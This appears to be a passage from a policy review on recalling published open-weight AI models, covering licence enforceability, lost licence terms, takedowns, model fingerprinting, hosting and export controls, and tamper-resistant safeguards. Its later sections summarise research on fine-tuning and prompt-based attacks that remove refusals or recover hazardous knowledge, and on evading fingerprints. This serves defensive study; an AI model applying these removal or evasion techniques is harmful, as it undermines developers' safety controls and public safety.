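Developers need an underlying legal right to enforce even a well-drafted clause. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley doubt that developers have one under US law.

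Copyright would be the best basis for a recall because it binds everyone, so an owner can sue even a stranger who got a copy from a friend and never saw the licence. But Henderson and Lemley think weights are probably not copyrightable. US copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes functional things such as procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

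Developers can reasonably reply that US courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program that somebody wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights in any form. They also doubt that developers could claim the weights as a compilation of the training data, since developers usually own little of that data and gather it by automated means. The code that comes with a model is probably copyrightable, but anyone who has the weights can run them with other software.

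Recent rulings have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule that copyright requires a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated picture. This supports Henderson and Lemley's argument, but the court did not have to decide who, if anyone, is the author of a model's weights.

European courts have considered whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In a case brought by Getty Images, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion did not contain such copies. The same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Both were first-instance decisions. If the Munich view prevails, a songwriter might have a stronger copyright claim over a published model than its developer has, and might demand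 its removal even if the developer wants to keep it available.

A developer can also rely on contract law, which does not require copyright but binds only those who agree to the contract. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, and the official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion use such buttons. But users often re-upload the models elsewhere with the terms altered or missing, and people who download those copies have not agreed to the developer's contract.

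A contract claim may fail even against someone who did click. Contracts in the United States fall under state law, and under the doctrine of preemption, state law cannot override federal law. The Copyright Act deliberately leaves some material free to copy, so a court may refuse to let a company take it back through standard terms. Courts disagree about when to do this:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the parties. Many other courts follow this decision.
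- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected an attempt by Genius, a lyrics website, to use its terms to stop the copying of lyrics it did not own.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that the social network X could not use its terms to build what amounted to a private copyright system over its users' posts.

A licence term's purpose affects its chances in court. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst. Bans on harmful use have better prospects because they protect interests such as privacy and public safety, which have little to do with copying. A recall clause also serves safety, but it controls copies by requiring users to delete files. A developer that invoked it to push customers onto a paid successor would look much like X or Genius. A clause limited to specified safety defects would therefore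 be easier to defend than a general right to recall.

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act adds little. Section 1201 forbids people to break technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, but nobody has to break anything to obtain published weights. The refusals trained into a model don't seem to count as such measures either. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning in ways that avoid them, is not circumvention under the section. A developer that encrypted its weights would have an access control, but would still have to show that the control protected a copyrighted work.

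Developers are in a much better position when they know who holds the model and have a signed agreement. The judge in the X case expressly excluded "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties" from the ruling, and a licence negotiated with a hospital group fits that description. It can set out recall duties, deadlines and inspections. Charging the hospital also helps, because Henderson and Lemley find that courts are less likely to strike down a contract that includes a promise to pay. A developer that limits distribution in this way can also keep the weights confidential. Trade-secret law may then help against someone who knowingly takes a leaked copy, even though that person signed nothing.

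The doubts about enforcement also matter less to cautious companies than to determined ones. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guidance for businesses, treats the licence as the first legal issue to check before using an open-weight model, and advises companies to plan for changes in its terms or in the model's availability. A company that takes this advice will probably obey a formal recall notice without testing the developer's rights in court.

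As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction for breach of its model terms. They suggest that developers are wary because a ruling that such terms are enforceable could be used against them, since they train on other people's websites, sometimes in breach of those sites' terms. A recall plan that depends on suing users could therefore fail because the developer chooses not to sue.

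### How licence terms get lost

A recall clause also has to reach the people who end up running the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often licence terms survive when programmers build a model into an application. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that mentioned any of the 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 "likes". They then analysed each program's structure to confirm that it loaded the model, which left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models, and compared each model's licence with the application's.

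In 35.5% of these model-to-application links, the application had dropped the restrictive terms and carried a permissive licence. Applications kept licences written specially for AI, which restrict how a model may be used, in only 0.4% of cases.

These figures probably overstate how often programmers broke the law. Many applications contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, so the programmer may never have distributed the weights, and the licence on the application's own code can legitimately differ from the model's. The figures are more worrying for recall, because someone who installs the application sees a permissive licence and has no reason to suspect that a component comes with a duty to delete it.

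*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 follow-up by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, examined models labelled with permissive licences. These licences require little more than that anyone passing on the work include the licence text and copyright notice. Yet 95.8% of 4,077 such models lacked the full licence text. Even when a model had the right documents, only 5.75% of the applications using it preserved its copyright notice. Programmers are evidently able to include these documents, since 74.2% of the applications had both a licence text and a copyright notice for their own code.

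Jewitt and colleagues warn that a model without its licence text may revert to default copyright, leaving its users with no permission to use it. If Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have no copyright, that default would not apply. Either way, missing notices make it harder in practice for a developer to recall a model, because users lose a way to find out whose model they are running and where to look for news of it.

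### Getting published copies taken down

A developer that recalls a published model has to tell those who hold copies. A good notice identifies the affected files by their hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, so that holders can check which version they have. It also describes the defect, sets a deadline and links to a replacement.

A gated download gives the developer a list of people to notify. On Hugging Face, a developer can require users to log in, share their contact details and accept terms before they receive the weights. But the list contains only the first recipients. Suppose they account for 60% of a model's use, the notice reaches 80% of that use, and 90% of the use it reaches stops. The share of use that continues, R, is then 1 − (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 57%. Even if everyone on the list complied, 40% would continue.

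In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within weeks they were circulating publicly. Meta then used another part of the DMCA, which lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove an infringing copy. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial repositories but eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests.

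Under the DMCA, a website that promptly removes a file after a takedown request is protected from liability, but the uploader can object. The site can then restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. Each objection would therefore have forced Meta to choose between backing down and paying for a lawsuit in which the other side could have argued that nobody owns copyright in weights.

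In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because they had missed a required toxicity test. Users had already copied the model and uploaded it elsewhere, which its Apache 2.0 licence allowed. The withdrawal was unusually fast, but it did not recall any of those copies.

Copies can also move from one model-sharing site to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. A site can remove copies only from its own servers, so a developer has to send removal requests to every large repository at once and keep checking for new uploads.

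Taking a model down is more effective than these cases suggest when applications download it automatically. If an application downloads the weights each time it is installed on a new machine, the next installation will fail, even if the application's owner never saw the recall notice. The model will keep running on machines that have already saved a copy. Withdrawal can therefore gradually reduce use by people who missed the notice, as they replace their machines, unless someone redirects the application to a mirror.

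Repositories can also search for copies more thoroughly than a developer can. Hugging Face can find every file on its servers with a given hash, including those under misleading names. Many uploaders declare which model theirs is based on, and Jewitt and colleagues used these declarations to trace models' ancestry in their 2026 audit. A hub could use the same declarations to list a recalled model's declared derivatives within hours, but it would need a different kind of evidence to find undeclared ones.

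### Recognising a derivative by its fingerprint

Hashes match only exact copies, so researchers have developed fingerprints to identify derivatives. Fingerprints are features of a model meant to survive modification. Some are planted before release, and others come from ordinary training.

To plant a fingerprint, the developer trains the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt that nobody would type by accident. If a suspect model gives that reply to the prompt, it probably descends from the original. The developer can run this test through an ordinary chat interface, without the suspect's weights. Researchers measure a fingerprint's reliability by its success rate, the share of secret prompts that produce the planted reply.

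Fine-tuning can erase these fingerprints. Further training on public instruction data cut the success rate of one fingerprint, HashChain, to zero in tests reported in *DNF* (2026) and close to zero in *EverTracer* (2025). A second fingerprint, IF, kept a 100% success rate in *DNF*, but its rate fell to zero on some Llama models in *EverTracer*.

The tests used different models and training data. *DNF* used 5,000 examples from each of two datasets, while *EverTracer* used three datasets with up to 52,000 examples. A developer that wants to use a fingerprint in a recall should therefore test it on its own model, with at least as much fine-tuning as its users are likely to do.

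Newer fingerprint designs seem to last longer. *DNF* found that rare or stylised triggers, such as prompts in Shakespearean English, resisted fine-tuning and merging better than a trigger based on code. *EverTracer* had more success with fingerprints that rely on what a model has memorised than with those that force a fixed reply. In *KinGuard* (2026), a new fingerprint kept a success rate near 100% when researchers merged a Llama 2 model with a mathematics model, which quickly erased two older fingerprints. Each paper compares its own design with older ones, so the results may overstate the new design's advantage. Attackers have also had little time to try to break the new designs.

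The alternative is to use an existing feature of the model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses refusal vectors, which capture how a model's internal numbers differ between requests it would refuse and requests it would answer. Models with a common ancestor tend to have similar vectors. In tests on 76 derivatives, the method identified models accurately and usually still worked after fine-tuning, merging and quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so it works for a repository that holds the file but not for an outsider using a chat interface.

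Refusal vectors work less well on derivatives whose safety training someone has deliberately broken, and these derivatives matter most after a recall for a dangerous capability. A developer could combine a refusal vector with a planted fingerprint, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. However, an attacker who knows about the fingerprints can test a modified model against them before publishing it.

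False alarms are also a problem in large searches. Jewitt and colleagues counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. A test that wrongly flagged one model in a thousand would flag about 1,900 unrelated models in a full scan. If the recalled model had 500 derivatives on the hub and the test found them all, roughly four out of five flagged models would be unrelated to it. A fingerprint match should therefore lead to a closer examination, and the uploader should have a chance to respond before the hub removes anything.

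Even a perfect fingerprint only identifies models that somebody can examine, so it cannot reveal a copy on a private machine. A developer also cannot count on it to detect a distilled model, although some planted replies might carry over if they appeared in the outputs used for training. Google's old terms treat a distilled model as a derivative that the user must delete after termination, but this may be very hard to enforce if nobody can prove where the model came from.

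### Hosts, clouds and export controls

A developer or government that cannot reach the people who hold copies of a model can put pressure on the companies those people depend on, mainly the large repositories and the cloud companies that rent out hardware. In 2026, most of the US debate about using these companies as chokepoints concerned Chinese models, especially after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

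Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations under special trade restrictions. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House also considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Both ideas returned after Kimi K3. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

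Of these measures, liability for hosts would affect running copies most directly. A cloud company cannot guarantee that any model is secure, so it would probably remove the affected ones from its catalogue, and customers who used them there would immediately lose access. The Entity List is less suited to cutting off access because it mainly restricts exports to the organisations on it, and a US company that already has the weights can run them without sending anything to Moonshot. Axios' source nevertheless expected a listing to cut off US access unless the government granted a licence.

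Cloud companies also differ in how much they know about what their customers run. When a cloud company offers a model as a ready-made service, it loads the weights itself and can stop at any time, like any other host. When it rents out bare machines, the customer loads the weights, and the cloud company may see only that its processors are busy. To find a recalled model there, it would have to scan customers' files. Many customers would refuse this, and encryption could defeat it. Anyone who promises that "the clouds will stop running it" therefore needs to specify whether the promise covers rented machines.

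In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), a technology-policy lecturer at Georgetown University, proposes a broader rule. The government would assess open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. It would enforce the ban through Hugging Face and US cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. MacCarthy responds to the objection that criminals would ignore the ban by arguing that they also ignore bans on guns and child sexual abuse material, and that governments still find those bans worthwhile.

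MacCarthy's argument holds for ordinary businesses, which would have little reason to seek out a banned model when legal ones are available. But he overstates how much bad actors would need a platform like Hugging Face or a large cloud company. LLaMA circulated without any official host in 2023, and people can run smaller models on their own computers. A ban would be more effective before publication than after, because the government could then stop the first copy from reaching the hubs.

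A US executive order of 2 June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or distributing AI models, according to K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). The White House's later framework for reviewing advanced models is voluntary, and Axios reports that it explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. A mandatory scheme might also face free-speech objections, since it is unclear whether US law treats model weights as speech (Vagle, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026).

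Export controls have a similar gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but not open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also concerned hosted models.

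Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The weights themselves are a poor chokepoint, because a file that anyone can download abroad no longer needs to be exported from the United States. Access to advanced chips and large cloud services is easier to control, at least for models too big to run on ordinary computers.

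Foreign developers can also supply substitutes. Lawfare reports that the day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and advertised it as a model that any enterprise could download and run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A US order to Hugging Face could make such models harder to find, but it would not bind a Chinese repository or a Brazilian data centre.

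MacCarthy accepts this limit and proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, starting with the safety talks then planned for September 2026. He points out that the two countries' police already work together against online scams and child abuse networks. He would also make compliance with US safety rules a condition of access to the US market, to give Chinese developers a reason to take part. A company that wants American customers might then be persuaded to withdraw a dangerous model from its own repositories. Stopping the copies people had already downloaded would still require some other method.

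## Safeguards meant to survive modification

A developer that cannot stop a published model from running may still be able to limit what the model will do. A tamper-resistant safeguard is a limit that the developer trains into the weights and intends to survive attempts to remove it. It does not stop any copy from running, so R, the share of copies that survive a recall, does not change. But if the safeguard works, the surviving copies do less harm, even when run by people who would ignore a recall notice.

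The refusals that most models learn in safety training are too fragile to survive modification, because fine-tuning can remove them and leave intact the knowledge they were meant to withhold. Casper and colleagues conclude that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult. Developers considering a safeguard therefore need to know how much effort it takes to remove and how much it reduces the model's usefulness.

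### The aim in exact terms

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, treat the problem as a contest. The developer releases weights with a safeguard, and an attacker with limited computing power then changes those weights. In simplified notation, the developer wants weights θ that meet two conditions:

H(a(θ)) ≤ τ for every modification a that costs at most B

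U(θ) ≥ u

Here a(θ) stands for the weights after a modification, H measures the harmful capability of the modified model, and τ is the highest value of H the developer will accept. B is the attacker's budget, which may be in money, computing time or training examples. U measures ordinary usefulness, and u is the minimum that would make the model worth releasing. Without the usefulness condition, a developer could solve the problem trivially by overwriting the weights with random numbers.

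Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since the same money could train a model of their own with no safeguard. This assumption sets an upper limit on the attacker's budget, B. Published tests use budgets far below that limit.

A single successful modification would refute the first condition, but experiments can't confirm it, because the word "every" also covers modifications nobody has tried. Sharing makes the condition harder to meet. If removing a safeguard costs $50,000, few people who want an unrestricted model would pay that, but they don't have to if one person pays and publishes the modified model. For a dangerous capability, the developer should therefore base B on the best-equipped person likely to try, in keeping with the any-copy test.

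### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as one that suppresses knowledge of biological weapons. The safeguard need not be durable at this stage. They then repeat the following cycle, 750 times in their main experiments:

1. Take the current weights and fine-tune them on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker might. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the program has read a batch of examples. This simulated attack is the inner loop.
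2. Measure how much the attacked version has recovered.
3. Go back to the weights as they were before the attack, and adjust them so that the same kind of attack would recover less. At the same time, correct any loss of ordinary ability. This is the outer loop.

The outer loop minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

λ₁ · (average recovery after simulated attacks) + λ₂ · (loss of ordinary ability)

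The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness. TAR measures the loss of ordinary ability by how well the model predicts harmless text and how far the values it computes internally have drifted from those of the model before this training. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the end of a 64-step attack would take too much computing. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the starting weights, and applies to those weights the correction calculated for the attacked version.

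The safeguard's success depended heavily on how training measured the attacker's recovery. An earlier method rewarded the model for making the attacker's error large. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the model then produced enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. They rewarded uncertainty instead, so that the attacked model would spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words. The simulated attacks then failed from start to finish.

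They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, against 26 fine-tuning attacks targeting biosecurity knowledge and 24 targeting each of two other subjects. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge without containing it. Random guessing scores 25%.

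| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | Best of four other methods after attacks (average) | General knowledge, undefended and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

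TAR did far better than the other methods on these averages, though it lowered the general knowledge score by about 10.6 percentage points. However, six of the 26 attacks raised the biosecurity score above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%, almost the level of the undefended model. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so the maximum is a better measure of security than the average.

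Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is weaker against kinds of fine-tuning unlike those it simulated. They say a developer can patch such gaps by adding the missing kinds to the simulation, and they show an example. This is a reasonable solution for a model still in training, but it doesn't help with one already published.

TAR did less to preserve refusals. After tampering, standard tricks for getting past refusals worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% of the time on the ordinary one. The TAR model also scored lower for conversational quality, at 6.3 out of 10 against 8.1.

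Luck also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's thesis at MIT, reports that the same attack can succeed from some starting conditions and fail from others. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, a tester who runs it once has a 90% chance of recording a successful defence, while an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

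### Making harmful retraining costly

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the earlier method that TAR improved on. The method aimed to produce a model that could be published but would save an attacker no work compared with training one from scratch.

Henderson and colleagues define the head start in two ways. If harmful training examples are scarce, the relevant quantity is

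E(n) = (best score from the published weights) − (best score from random weights)

where the attacker trains both models on the same n harmful examples and may search equally hard for good training settings. A model that fully blocks the task has an E of zero or less. If examples are plentiful, even random weights will eventually learn the task, so the head start consists of the computing the attacker saves. Henderson and colleagues tested only the first case.

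Their small experiment used a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify each person's profession but resist being retrained to identify gender. As in TAR, training simulated the attacker's fine-tuning and then adjusted the starting weights against it. An attacker who then tried 50 combinations of settings did about as badly at identifying gender as one starting from random weights, regardless of the number of examples. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning gave nearly this result, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. A simpler method that removed gender information without simulating any retraining had no visible effect.

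This approach requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and to have examples of it. Henderson and colleagues warned against over-confidence because they expected attackers to find ways around some of these techniques. They did not test whether people could still retrain a blocked model for a wide range of harmless purposes, which is a main reason for downloading weights.

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes SEAM, a method that goes further and tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning works by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the error fastest. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in opposing directions. If g_h is the gradient of the error on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on benign ones, a small step of size η that reduces the harmful error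 changes the benign error by approximately

−η (g_h · g_b)

When the two gradients oppose each other, their product g_h · g_b is negative and the whole expression is positive. Each step towards harmful skill therefore makes the model worse at everything else, so an attacker who trains away the refusals is left with a model that no longer works well.

The calculation holds only for small steps and for the benign examples the developer used. The SEAM paper leaves open whether an attacker could train for a harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's other abilities. This is an obvious attack, so a developer should want an answer before relying on the method.

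The name can also mislead people who are looking for a way to recall a model. A self-destructing model deteriorates only if someone retrains it in a particular way, and that person can start again from the original file. The developer cannot make it stop working on demand or after a certain date.

A related problem is stopping a released model from learning a harmful skill it never had. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can prevent a model from acquiring a designated capability from new training data while keeping the model useful. Like the method of Henderson and colleagues, its approach requires the developer to designate the capability before release.

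### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

TAR and SEAM start from a model that has already learned dangerous material and are meant to keep people from reaching it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning that material, so that an attacker would have to supply it (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025).

O'Brien and colleagues searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. Their stricter filter removed all of these documents, about 8.4% of the main collection. A weaker version applied the same rule to the main collection, but in the final stage of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered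 and some on unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each model.

The filtered models knew much less about the target subject, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. By the researchers' comparison, the best safeguards added after training could withstand less than a tenth as much tampering.

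The filtered models also regained no dangerous knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. A cooperative company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

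O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still a modest budget in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips, which many individuals could afford to rent, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They see the cost of good training data as a more promising barrier. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to build, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to assemble. But once somebody publishes such a dataset, later attackers pay only for the computing.

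Supplying the missing information in the prompt can also get around filtering, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but easy with a particular scientific abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could still use facts they had not learned in training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defence the researchers tested resisted fine-tuning combined with the supplied text.

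How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if an attacker can find the information with a search tool, the model probably gives them little extra help. That seems right for a simple fact, but less so for a paper that a novice could not follow alone. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search their own field better than outsiders, so a model ignorant of biology might also make poorer use of what it finds. They knew of no direct test of this idea in large models, and of no tamper-resistant safeguard against giving a model search tools.

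Filtering could be part of a release plan that keeps some access revocable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host of a filtered model could let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge. A developer could extend this to published weights by releasing the filtered model and hosting only the database. The developer could then end access to the database at any time, but users would keep anything they had already copied from it.

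Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has done less to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, and researchers who examined OpenAI's gpt-oss found one implementation of filtering ineffective. Filtering may be especially difficult for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as assistants.

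More recent work shows how much a result can depend on the measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

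| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The 2.09 million tokens in the last row are only 0.01% of the tokens that model was trained on, though a developer could truthfully advertise the result as a twentyfold improvement in tamper resistance. At the speed of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a model nearly seven times as large, processing them would take about seven minutes. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, attackers overcame every method.

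The two studies measured different things on models of different sizes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, even though filtering resisted 305 million tokens in one and was overcome by 100,000 in the other. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer expert questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted the next word of a medical paper. A model can probably improve at prediction by picking up the vocabulary and phrasing of such papers, well before it learns much medicine. Answering expert questions is closer to what a developer worries about, but it still falls some way short of practical help with a weapon.

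### What outside tests have found

Developers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench* to test many models and defences in the same way. Two of their nine kinds of tampering imitated innocent customisation, six used harmful training data, and one altered the model's internal numbers while it was running. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and reported the most damaging. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

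The main results count only attacks that reduced the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%, because a damaged model may agree to every request and still be useless. Without this limit, an attacker seeking harmful answers reduced one model's accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%.

Under this rule, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but even before any attack, the model with TAR was only about 18% accurate on the same test, against 45% without the defence. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of that drop to answers in the wrong format; the rest came from incorrect answers.

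They then applied seven defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. Some defences did better when the attack was much weaker, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. Tuning one of them, Booster, for this weaker attack cut the harm score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, Booster and a version of TAR both left scores of at least 0.82. These defences may therefore help somewhat against accidental damage or a half-hearted attack, but developers should not count on them against a determined one. Larger models did no better in preliminary tests, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached a harm score of 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning.

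TamperBench's results show that a developer cannot assume a defence will carry over between refusal and expert knowledge. Because the benchmark measures whether a model refuses, its results do not refute filtering, which works by leaving a model unable to help, or directly contradict TAR's results on expert knowledge.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, questioned whether attackers need to fine-tune. A model with TAR or SEAM still contains most of what it learned in its original training, so an attacker may only need to elicit that knowledge. Kuo and colleagues tested two well-known methods that require no further training. Across several models and three sets of harmful requests, attack success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On one set, the rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from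 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

The developers of these defences have some grounds to object. Tamirisa and colleagues had said that TAR addressed fine-tuning but not attacks through prompts. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own versions of the defences, and their TAR simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original. In their main results, they counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 variations worked, which overstates the success of a single attempt. However, ten well-chosen variations recovered about 85% of the full effect on average. An attacker who has the weights can also use any method that works, including those a defence was not designed to stop.

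As a partial remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose adding one of the simple methods to the attacks that the model trains against, which reduced attack success rates by 10% to 20%. This is useful, but it continues the pattern in which each defence covers the attacks its designers thought of.

The general picture had changed little by November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge tend to hide it rather than remove it, and that researchers have undone leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even when removal succeeds, a capable model can still use that knowledge if someone puts it in the prompt. The framework describes newer ideas, such as mathematically verifiable limits on a model's behaviour, as promising but not yet demonstrated on frontier models.

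### How to read a claim of tamper resistance

"Tamper-resistant" means little without the conditions of the test. Someone choosing a release route, or judging another developer's choice, should ask for four things.

The number of training steps used to test a safeguard is hard to interpret alone, because a step may cover eight examples or eight thousand. Testers should also report the tokens, the hardware and the approximate cost, including the cost of obtaining the data. They should state whether the safeguard failed at that budget or they stopped testing there, and compare the budget with what a plausible attacker could spend. A safeguard that takes an attacker a weekend to remove is of little use against an organised group, though it might deter a casual user.

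A defence tested only against fine-tuning may fail against something simpler, as TAR and SEAM did. Tests should include methods that the designers did not train against, combinations of methods, and information supplied in the prompt. Testers should run each several times with different settings and report the worst result as well as the average. Testing by outsiders also helps. A review of the field by Casper and colleagues found that designers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred, according to Hossain and colleagues.

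Refusing a request, failing a multiple-choice test and being unable to help with a real project are different results. Multiple-choice scores can mislead even as measures of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed many questions that a model could answer without knowing the subject. Claims about a model's capability should also be limited to the subjects tested, because a model that lacks knowledge of biological viruses may still be very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

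The developer should report how much less useful the safeguard makes the model, even before any attack, since every legitimate user bears that loss. An average over many subjects may hide a large loss in the subject closest to the dangerous knowledge. In *DETER*, for example, suppressing medical knowledge reduced performance in biology more than in general subjects. Such a loss would matter much more to a vaccine laboratory than to a school. A safeguard that resists harmful training may also hinder holders who need to fine-tune the model in a neighbouring field.

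The claim also needs a comparison with other models, because an attacker will use an equally capable model without the safeguard if one is already free to download. Henderson and colleagues made this point about restrictions on access, and it applies equally to safeguards inside the weights. A developer releasing the most capable open model in its class therefore has the most to gain from a durable safeguard, at least until a rival catches up.

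### Faults discovered after release

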